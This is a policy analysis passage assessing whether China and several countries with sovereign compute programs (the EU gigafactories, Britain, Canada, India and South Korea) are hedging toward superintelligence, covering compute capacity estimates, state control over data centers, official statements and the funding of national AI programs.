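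Even on the right basis, 2.2 million H100-equivalents overstates what China could use for one large training run. The count adds up peak speeds, which chip makers do not all define in the same way. Nvidia also advertises a peak for the H100 that is twice as high but applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros. If officials added up such figures, the total would need to be halved. The total also includes the full speed of old chips, even those without the memory or fast links that a large model needs.

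The chips come from Nvidia and several Chinese makers, partly because of the export controls. A training run normally has to wait for its slowest chips, and software written for one make often won't run on another. The trade association that Hanso cites found that data centers used different operating systems and that some jobs written for AI chips were sent to centers with only ordinary processors. In April 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under MIIT, still listed mixed hardware and slow networks among the main limits on the industry.

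The hardware is also spread across many sites. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) reports that only 52 facilities had more than 10,000 AI chips each in September. According to an earlier report by the academy (2025), training a large foundation model requires a center of at least about that size, while smaller centers can adapt finished models or train small ones. More than 80 percent of the capacity is in the eight hubs, but a hub can be as large as a province. The private line in Hanso's example carries one gigabit per second, while each H100 in a large training cluster commonly has its own link of 400 gigabits per second.

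The largest single machine in these reports is the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Its state-backed maker announced it in July 2026, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). If each accelerator matched an H100, which probably overstates its performance, and ran at 40 percent of its peak, the cluster could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about five months and complete a training run of 10^28 operations in eight years.

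The trade association found racks only 34 to 41 percent full in three western clusters. In principle, low utilization does not reduce what is available for a dash, because idle machines would be the easiest for a government to take. But many were idle because they had the wrong chips, poor software or slow connections, which would also hamper a training run. The problem may be easing, since People's Daily found China Mobile's data center in Qingyang running at full capacity in 2026.

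A rough calculation shows how much these problems could matter. The whole fleet of 2.2 million H100-equivalents, at 40 percent of peak, would finish a run of 10^28 operations in about four months. Suppose instead that half the capacity is at sites large enough to help, that two-thirds of that half can run the same software, and that the chips reach 30 percent of peak because the work is spread over several sites. That leaves about 730,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about 17 months. These fractions are guesses, and a better estimate of any of them could easily double or halve the answer.

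MIIT aims to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). That is about 9.8 million H100-equivalents, not much more than OpenAI's planned Ohio campus would hold at today's ratio of chips to power. Reaching the target would take growth of a little under 40 percent a year from September 2026, compared with 146 percent over the previous year. Beijing may well exceed the target, but a government that expected to need an enormous amount of compute soon would probably have set a higher one.

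An official of the China Center for Information Industry Development, which co-organized the conference that Xinhua covered, expects inference to account for 85 percent of the 2030 capacity. This fits a country that mainly wants to use AI, but it doesn't rule out a hedge toward superintelligence, because AI agents that did research would also run on inference chips.

### Who could order a dash

Three state-owned telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are probably the leading participants in East Data West Computing, according to Chinese analysts whom Hanso cites. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile is building AI data center parks that will each draw about a gigawatt. China Telecom, which calls its cloud service the "National Cloud", has very large clusters in Beijing and Shanghai and has published a language model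 with trillions of parameters. Because the state owns these companies, it can tell them what to run, whereas an American president would need a priority order and money from Congress to do the same with Oracle.

The government can also track about 72 percent of the country's AI computing capacity, including how busy it is, through the test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory. Chinese officials planning a dash for superintelligence would at least know where most of the chips are. The US government has no equivalent platform, and in 2025 it dropped its rule that companies report their largest clusters.

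No one can yet use the system to command them. Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, described three stages in July 2026. The first is a live inventory of the country's computing, which is about 70 percent complete. In the second, over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate jobs within companies or between cooperating ones. The last stage, in which jobs move freely between providers, could take "one or two decades". A China Mobile manager told People's Daily that it was still an open question whether the network needed a single scheduling authority. The separate national computing service platform, with more than 10,000 business users, is mostly a marketplace.

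China would not need a finished network for a dash, because the leadership could call the heads of a dozen companies and tell them to clear their largest clusters. The slow timetable is therefore weak evidence that China could not act quickly. It is better evidence that the network's designers were not thinking about a dash, because a simple system for emergency takeovers would have been much easier to build than a national marketplace.

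Private companies are a bigger complication. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have their own data centers, and the best-known Chinese models come from private developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. By mid-2026, 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in Inner Mongolia, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan (about $28 billion). Alibaba has also shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips that it designed itself.

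The national totals do not break down capacity by owner, so the private share of frontier training capacity is uncertain, but it is probably the majority. Companies that train leading models need large, well-connected clusters and keep them busy, while the academy's 2025 report singles out centers built by local governments and state investment platforms as disappointing. On average, the compute that the state controls most directly is the least suited to a rapid push toward superintelligence.

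Beijing has more power over private companies than Washington does. In a crisis it can requisition their resources. Once the government orders a mobilization, the National Defense Mobilization Law also requires most working-age adults to do support work, whereas the American law for priority orders does not cover employment. But mobilization is public, so it would suit a war better than a secret project.

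Short of that, the state usually gets its way through incentives. Charles Sun of Yale, writing for DigiChina, says it makes cooperation the cheapest choice through discounts, subsidized electricity and government contracts, rather than directing firms to build particular models. In the same collection, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang notes that an earlier crackdown on technology companies frightened investors. A company that remembers the crackdown would be unlikely to refuse a direct request. But Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, saw no sign in February 2026 that Beijing was taking over the data centers of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

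### The dispute over Beijing's aims

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the fullest case that China's government is serious about AGI. It starts with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which lists research on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city published measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI". Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That August, the State Council's AI+ plan set milestones for spreading the technology through the economy by 2027, 2030 and 2035.

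Jamestown mainly argues that Beijing is pursuing better models and wider use together, so a policy full of applications doesn't show that it has given up on AGI. This is a fair correction to anyone who treats the two as alternatives. But the claim is hard to test, because a document about hospitals or factories can then count as evidence for an AGI strategy.

Chan reads the same record differently. The phrase from 2017 appears once, in passing. The AI+ plan does not directly mention AGI, and the passages Jamestown quotes from it are about AI agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises". Xi did not mention AGI at the Politburo session either.

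Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, as opposed to a program that does one task. Chan thinks officials usually mean the second. But he also quotes a 2023 People's Daily article that equates the term with "strong AI" and says such a system can "generalize and make inferences in a human-like way". That is close to what American companies call AGI, though a good chatbot might also fit the description.

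The most authoritative recent text is the 15th Five-Year Plan. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, and encourages the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". DigiChina contributor Johanna Costigan says this is the closest the plan gets to AGI. The government's 2026 work report, which sets out more immediate tasks, does not mention AGI. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but does not want to stake the country's future on it. Paul Triolo, another contributor, notes that the plan also explores building "ultra-large" AI computing clusters, which would be useful for training a frontier model.

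Chan adds tests based on what the government does. A government racing to AGI would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could, bring computing under central control and stop companies from giving their best models away. In early 2026, Beijing was limiting imports to protect its own chip makers, treating the national network as a long-term project and promoting open models. These choices are better evidence than speeches because each involves a trade-off. The import limits in particular look like insurance, since the government gave up computing power now to depend less on an American supplier later.

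Two of the indicators have since changed slightly. The April decision raised the status of the national network, and by July the press had reported that China might restrict access to some open models. Xi again endorsed open-source AI in July. Neither change is the sudden shift that Chan said would worry him.

Chan's reading is the better one for the central government, though the two readings differ less than they seem to. In both, Beijing funds research on general AI and talks about it in public, but the readings differ on how important it is. Neither shows that the government wants superintelligence.

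Some Chinese companies want superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would move beyond AGI to a superintelligence "capable of iterative self-improvement". His counterparts at DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot say their goal is AGI.

### What officials said in 2026

Xi (2026) came closest to discussing superintelligence in his *Keynote speech* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17. He asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", called for AI that is "always under human control", and promised measures to "forestall loss of control". He did not mention superintelligence, and most of the speech was about growth, openness and help for developing countries.

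Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. She doubts he meant the term as Western safety researchers do, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group sees a real change in attitude and links it to the progress of Chinese models, which made their dangers less hypothetical.

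Xi's phrase could be read as ruling out superintelligence, if a superintelligence would by its nature escape human control. But a government confident in its safeguards could build one and claim to have kept the promise. The speech contained no threshold or test for deciding between these readings.

In September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to recent calls from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also argued that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Guo did not endorse a slowdown. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance.

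His tone was milder the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo said governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI from getting out of control. He pointed to the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and recommends countermeasures. He also said no country or company could solve the problem alone. That claim might be sincere or a reason not to act first.

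The American habit of calling all AI "super intelligence" then confused matters. After Xi's state visit later that month, the White House said the two presidents had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American side's choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The governments also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Going by the American usage, this dialogue is about AI in general, so the agreement doesn't prove that China has acknowledged or renounced a superintelligence program.

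### The five conditions

China may meet the nearness condition, but by a smaller margin than the United States. Its companies can train advanced models, but a lag of about six months behind the American leaders would make its shortest defensible breakout time more than a year and possibly two. The upper end of the range remains above fifteen years. China could probably bring its chips together faster than the United States because its government faces fewer legal obstacles. Having fewer chips, of more varied types, would put China at the greatest disadvantage if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

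The case that China is hedging is weakest on whether the hedge is a deliberate choice. The government planned East Data West Computing before the AI boom, to use energy in western China and spread investment. Some of the later growth came from local officials chasing subsidies and property investors looking for new investments. Demand explains much of the rest. Token use in China rose from about 1 trillion a day at the start of 2025 to 140 trillion by March 2026, according to figures the Fujian government (2026) published. The five-year plan's lines on general-purpose AI and ultra-large clusters are as consistent with wanting a strong AI industry as with wanting to keep the option of superintelligence open.

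China has shown no public sign of the restraint that a hedge requires. Beijing has announced no cap on training runs and no rule against automated AI research, and it lets Alibaba talk openly about building superintelligence. After Xi's speech, Schaefer expected stricter testing before companies release models, but a release rule would not stop a company from training a more powerful model and using it internally. Because China is behind the leaders in AI, any restraint would also be harder to distinguish from inability.

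China does not meet the condition of denial either, although it could do so more easily than the United States. In the statements above, officials do not deny that China is seeking superintelligence, and their silence so far leaves them uncommitted. The new vocabulary makes a denial awkward for an American diplomat, but China's foreign ministry still calls the technology artificial intelligence. A denial would also be consistent with Xi's promises of human control.

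State control is the condition that China meets best. The government owns the main telecom companies, can see nearly three-quarters of the country's AI hardware and has legal powers over the rest. Most of the people and clusters that produce the leading models are in private companies, where its control is weaker, but those companies have strong reasons to cooperate. A Chinese hedge would therefore be easier to operate than an American one.

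China's open models are evidence against a hedge, because a government saving resources for a later push toward superintelligence would have little reason to let rivals download its companies' best work. Together with the limits on Nvidia imports and the effort to fill idle data centers, the open models suggest that Beijing mainly wants a large domestic AI industry that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. A much stronger case for a hedge would need something like a few of the largest clusters joined by very fast links, an authority able to clear commercial customers off them, and orders to prepare for a training run that no company had asked for.

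## Sovereign compute funds in Europe, Asia and Canada

Many governments outside the United States and China also pay for domestic AI computing, usually citing sovereignty. They mostly mean that no foreign company or court should be able to cut off or inspect the AI services their country relies on. The same machines could be a first step toward superintelligence, but these programs are small, and as of early December 2026 the largest European one had not yet chosen its builders.

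### Five programs

The European Union plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", privately run data centers that will sell part of their capacity to public authorities. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, is running the competition. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), four medium-sized projects must each start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 75,000. Three larger ones must each start with at least 40,000 and grow to 100,000. The minimums total 220,000 at first and 600,000 after expansion.

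The EU and its member states will promise to buy computing time from the gigafactories once the machines work, rather than pay to build them. The EU's purchases are limited to 17 percent of the cost of a project's computing equipment, and member states must at least match that amount. *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), from the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, puts the total at up to €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors. So far the EU has committed only €1 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Another €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028.

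Progress has been slow. The European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. A year later nobody had begun to build a gigafactory, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) set a November 12 deadline for bids, with winners due in early 2027 and operations within 18 months. The deadline for the larger projects later moved to December 3. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for medium-sized projects until February 2027 because some governments needed more time to settle their budgets. The first gigafactory may therefore not open until the second half of 2028.

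The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits up to £2 billion in direct funding for public supercomputers by 2030. More than £1 billion is for the AI Research Resource, a group of public machines that is supposed to grow from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". Up to £750 million more is for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026) describes a long argument between the Labour government and its predecessor over whether anyone had ever set money aside for the Edinburgh machine.

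Measuring the British program in AI exaFLOPS makes it look larger than it is. Nearly all of the 21 AI exaFLOPS come from Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. That is almost 4 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, about four times an H100's 16-bit peak, because the figure assumes 8-bit numbers, half of them zeros. Adjusting for this factor of four gives about 5,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 and about 105,000 in 2030.

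Canada's 2024 strategy set aside C$2 billion over five years for public supercomputers, private data centers and help with smaller companies' computing bills. The IndiaAI Mission mostly relies on chips owned by private cloud companies and pays part of the bill when approved users rent them. South Korea has been promised more chips than any other single country in this section. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000, about 50,000 for the government's program and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver.

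Most of the figures below for Canada, India and South Korea date from 2024 and 2025, and their fleets have probably grown since.

| Program | Public money | Chips promised | Chips running | Stated purpose | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion, with at least €2 billion in the first phase | At least 600,000 H100-equivalents | None | Competitiveness and sovereignty | Researchers, public bodies and companies, including foreign ones |
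| UK Compute Roadmap | Up to £2 billion by 2030 | About 105,000 H100-equivalents by 2030 | About 5,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 | Science, growth and sovereign capability | Researchers, start-ups and the government's AI units |
| Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | C$2 billion over five years | No total in the strategy | A few thousand, mostly at universities | Domestic research and industry | Researchers and companies |
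| IndiaAI Mission | 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, partly for compute | 10,000 at first | About 38,000 for rent from private clouds at the end of 2025 | Cheap compute and AI made in India | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies |
| South Korea's AI computing program | 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion) for the first purchase | More than 260,000, about 50,000 of them for the government | No major known site by June 2026 | Domestic models and industry | Companies, universities and public bodies |

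Europe's public supercomputers include JUPITER, in Germany, which EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places among the world's ten most powerful. A second machine of its class is due in France in 2027. But JUPITER has only about 24,000 H100-equivalents, and a high rank among scientific supercomputers is a poor guide to a country's place in AI because the ranking omits most of the companies' largest clusters.

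Britain has added to its plans since the roadmap. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) set aside up to £250 million for rented cloud capacity and promised a sixfold expansion of the Cambridge supercomputer by spring 2026. In June, Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) reported another strategy to support British AI start-ups.

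### The programs next to one American site

In December 2025 the Abilene site was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, or roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than all seven gigafactories together are required to have when they open. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that Europe's publicly reported major AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The EU had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, compared with around 75 percent for the United States.

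The gigafactories would do little to change this. Their total minimum of 600,000 H100-equivalents is about 3 percent of the world's stock in May 2026, and that stock will be much larger by the time the gigafactories are complete. xAI's Colossus 2 alone would already hold about 860,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of 1.1 kilowatts each.

South Korea's promised fleet shows what a middle-sized power could do with its chips if it could pool them. Suppose that all 260,000 chips arrive, that each one equals 2.5 H100s, and that a training run gets 40 percent of their peak speed:

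260,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 2.6 × 10^20 operations per second

The fleet could repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in about 22 days and complete a run of 10^28 operations in about 15 months. However, the chips belong to the government and several rival companies, and will be in different places. The government's 50,000 chips would need about four months for the smaller run and more than six years for the larger one. One of the EU's larger gigafactories, built out to its minimum size, would need nearly five months for the smaller run and nearly eight years for the larger one.

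These times cover only the final run, not the experiments that lead up to it. Four or five months is still short enough for a government with a good research team to train a model as large as the leading ones of 2025. But the government would be reproducing what American companies had already done, and they would have moved on to newer models by then.

### What the money protects against

The funds offer the best protection against the loss of foreign cloud services. EuroHPC JU requires that a European-controlled organization lead each gigafactory and that staff inside the EU run its critical systems. Operating data must stay in the EU, beyond the reach of foreign courts and security agencies. A hospital or ministry that rented computing from a gigafactory could probably keep working if the US government ordered American cloud companies to stop serving it.

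A large gap in the protection is that big foreign cloud companies may become a gigafactory's main customers and resell their share of its capacity through services that need not meet the sovereignty conditions. EuroHPC JU allows this because a new site needs reliable income, but it still requires operators to screen the final users. Open Future objects that the customers large enough to keep a gigafactory in business will probably include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. EuroHPC JU asks bidders for a plan to widen their customer base over time, but a site that depended on one American tenant would have trouble refusing that tenant's demands.

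Local chips offer less protection against losing access to foreign models. A country can keep using a model whose weights it holds, such as an open one, but most leading American models are closed. Even an authorized local copy would fall behind without updates from the developer. In 2026 the US government put an export control on Anthropic's model Fable, and for a time nobody could use it. Anthropic released a later version to the general public in November. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the episode had made export controls on models a much more realistic prospect. He did not think it showed discrimination against allies, since Americans had lost access too.

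Protection against the loss of foreign chips is weaker still, because all five programs rely on American designs. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that gigafactories can get hardware. EuroHPC JU expects bidders to plan for European software within four years of opening, but it only encourages them to use European chips. Installed machines would keep working after an embargo, which might give a country a few years to find another supplier. This protection is temporary, because companies replace such equipment every three to six years.

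### How much compute a country needs

Whether these funds are enough depends on what a government wants the chips for. *Datacenter Delusions* (Leicht, 2025) describes four thresholds that a national program might aim for.

| Threshold | What the country could do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized inference | Run AI that is too sensitive, urgent or important to leave abroad, such as software for a power grid | Secure data centers sized to those particular services |
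| All domestic inference | Run all the AI that its people and companies use | Far more capacity, often at a higher price than imported AI |
| Narrow training | Train its own specialized models, for example on military secrets | Perhaps a small number of the newest chips |
| Frontier training | Build models that compete with the world's best | Huge amounts of compute and many of the best researchers |

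A country could also build more compute than it needs and export the surplus, as an oil producer does. Leicht guesses that this would take around 5 percent of world supply. He thinks only the Gulf states have a serious chance, with data centers they share with foreign firms.

Leicht argues that most countries are not building for any of these purposes. In 2025, typical plans were for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years. Few included special security or ambitious training, and governments had not worked out how much inference they would need. Leicht expects such projects to struggle because renting out small batches of chips at short notice brings in unreliable income, and American companies and Gulf states can charge less.

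Leicht rejects the defense that general-purpose chips keep a country's options open. He argues that secure inference, cheap inference and large-scale training need different chips and buildings, so a government has to choose early. He also doubts that a small fleet does much to preserve a country's options, since a project that finds no customers will lose political support before the country needs it. This is a serious problem for the idea that these funds are hedges, because a government has to maintain a hedge for years.

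The criticism is probably somewhat less true now than when he made it. EuroHPC JU has since written detailed security rules and requires evidence that customers exist. India has used its program for a definite purpose, giving Sarvam, a start-up that builds models for Indian languages, 4,096 H100s for about six months. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could do about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, roughly a twentieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. That is a reasonable amount of compute for a specialized national model, so India has arguably crossed the threshold for narrow training. British researchers can do similar work on Isambard-AI.

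None of the five is close to training a frontier model. EuroHPC JU hopes the gigafactories will do so, but even they may not suit what Europeans want. Open Future points out that the EU is betting on very large facilities before it knows whether European companies and public bodies will need computing in that form.

### Whether an ally could rely on a larger partner

A country too weak to pursue superintelligence alone might do it under a stronger country's protection, a strategy Vipin Narang calls "sheltered pursuit" in his work on nuclear proliferation. Washington sheltered Pakistan's nuclear program in this way. An American ally might hope for similar treatment of its AI project, with Washington shielding it from China or at least not interfering.

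But the United States has much more to lose this time. It already had thousands of nuclear weapons in the 1980s, so a Pakistani bomb did not threaten its position. If sole possession of superintelligence is what matters, an ally that built its own would remove most of the American advantage. American companies would also lose customers to the allied system. And while Pakistan got its centrifuge technology largely from Europe, an allied AI project would have to buy its most important equipment from the United States.

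Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposed that a coalition of the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan take on such a project. Members would pay their full contributions at the start, so that none could withdraw, and then leave the work to a company modeled on the American labs. He estimates that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years and use about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is roughly 7.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twelve times the full minimum for the EU's gigafactories.

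Leicht calls these figures educated guesses and does not expect the project to happen. The US government could refuse to export the chips, and American companies could withhold the coding agents that now do much of the work in a leading lab. The US government could also retaliate in unrelated areas, such as tariffs or intelligence for Ukraine. Leicht thinks the project might get around this if American officials assumed it would fail, as earlier attempts to catch up have, and did not bother to stop the chips until it was too late. But a government can hardly base its strategy on being underestimated, and being underestimated would not be shelter in Narang's sense.

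Insurance hedging, the strategy Narang attributes to Japan, fits these countries better. An ally could say that it would build its own frontier AI if it lost access to American models, much as Japan hinted that it might build a nuclear bomb if American protection failed. Leicht similarly would rather the allies cooperated with the United States, but would support the joint project if cooperation failed and governments were willing to pay.

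The threat is not very believable. Japan already had the material for a bomb, while the AI coalition would need about four years and millions of chips that the United States could refuse to sell. Levite's definition of hedging requires a country's own technical capacity, and the coalition's would be largely borrowed. Waiting would not help the coalition as it does in Gan's model, where the leader has paused. Leicht thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the joint project's cost, because the leaders would be further ahead and chips would be harder to get.

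Leicht calls the cheaper strategies "hedges" too, but in the investor's sense. A country that relies on American models is betting that the US government will stay friendly, that good AI will become cheap and widely available, or that cheaper imitators will keep up. It can spread its risk across these bets without having its own route to superintelligence.

### Trading a place in the supply chain

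The more practical proposals would give countries a share of what American companies build. In the version Leicht prefers, a country lets a lab build a large data center on its territory, and the lab guarantees that country's market the same models the American market gets. Labs are short of computing for inference, and some would like to depend less on a single country. Leicht thinks a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would be enough to make a deal.

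Many allies would find it hard to build that fast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the typical time from a project's approval to its first running chips is 34 months in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States. A government that wanted bargaining power from its data centers would probably gain more by speeding up grid connections than by paying for more chips.

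Leicht advises governments to deal with the labs rather than with Washington, because the US government tends to bring unrelated demands into negotiations. In December 2025, for example, it raised food standards in talks over a technology agreement with Britain. Labs can be unreliable too. OpenAI later backed away from its planned British site, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Still, a lab with a contract and a data center abroad would have a reason to lobby against export controls on its models.

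Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, objected that the labs would be powerless if the US government ordered them to cut off foreigners in an emergency. Leicht largely accepts this. His deal is meant to protect ordinary commercial access. For access to the most dangerous models, he thinks allies would have to meet American security standards, probably including limits on their companies' ties to China. So the deal would give an ally the least protection when a superintelligence was close and the ally needed it most.

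Some allies have stronger bargaining positions because the United States cannot make advanced chips without them. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japan supplies other equipment. Together they could offer the United States continued exclusive supply in return for chips. They could also threaten to limit their exports or, at the extreme, to sell to China. Leicht thinks a well-coordinated group could make this work. A country acting alone would invite retaliation it could not easily survive.

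Computing capacity itself might provide some leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with even a few percent of the world's supply could do real damage by credibly threatening to take it offline. The EU might reach that share, but its gigafactories would mostly serve Europeans, who would be the first to suffer from a shutdown.

An ally could ask for more than access, such as a guarantee that any American superintelligence would refuse to help subdue that ally. This would address the main fear, but nobody knows how the ally could verify that the system would refuse, or stop its owner from retraining it later. The ally would also have less leverage once AI helped the United States make its own memory and chip equipment, so the time to demand such terms would be before superintelligence exists.

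None of these bargains is a hedge, because the United States would keep the decisive capability. NATO's nuclear sharing is a closer parallel. Germany and Italy host American nuclear bombs that their own aircraft could drop in a war, but the United States keeps custody of the bombs and decides whether to release them.

### The five conditions

None of the five programs meets the condition of nearness. The countries have good researchers, and much of Google DeepMind is in London, but an American company owns that lab. The estimate of one to more than fifteen years for the leading countries assumes millions of chips and a team that already trains the best models. A government with neither would first have to get both, and Leicht's sketch suggests that reaching the frontier alone could take four years and cost far more than any of these funds.

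There is no good evidence that governments are deliberately keeping a route to superintelligence open. Some official aims do go beyond cheap computing for universities. EuroHPC JU wants Europe to be able to train frontier models, and the UK government wants a "stake in frontier AI". An official who privately hoped to pursue superintelligence later would support the same policies. But frontier AI ordinarily means the best current models, and the stated goals of supporting industry, science and independence are enough to explain spending on this scale.

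Countries that could not make the final effort to build superintelligence anyway are not showing restraint by forgoing it. The EU comes closest to having a rule that might one day restrain it. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. These are safety requirements, and developers that meet them may keep building larger models.

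The programs also give no evidence of denial, in the sense of sponsors telling other countries that they have ruled out superintelligence. The sponsors describe what the computing is for, and they have little reason to deny anything because nobody suspects them of being close to superintelligence.

Governments differ in how much control they have over the computing they support. Britain has the most control over its machines. The government funded them, sets the priorities for their use, and guarantees dedicated computing for its AI Security Institute and its Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. India can decide whose computing bills to subsidize, but private companies own the chips. South Korea's government can direct the use of the chips it buys, which are about a fifth of the promised total. The EU and its member states will be large customers of the gigafactories,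 and a public body must approve major changes of ownership or purpose.

The EU's program comes closest to a hedge, mainly because a clause in the tender lets public authorities ask a gigafactory for an undivided block of computing, ahead of other customers, for an exceptionally heavy job such as training a large foundation model. A government planning a rapid push toward superintelligence would want that right. The gigafactories would also be much larger than Britain's machines, and EuroHPC JU wants them to be able to handle work with both civilian and military uses.

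The clause is much weaker than it looks, because the operator has to provide the block only on a "best-efforts basis" and the two sides must agree on the arrangements. EuroHPC JU published it in an open call for tenders, and any public buyer that had paid for a share of a large machine would want to be able to run large jobs on it. The clause also doesn't require the operator to handle classified data, which a secret national project would normally need. The program would look much more like a hedge if the EU later bought out most of a gigafactory's capacity, linked several of the sites for joint training and gave one authority the power to remove their commercial customers. For now, the EU is trying to protect itself against dependence on American suppliers, though it still relies on them for chips.
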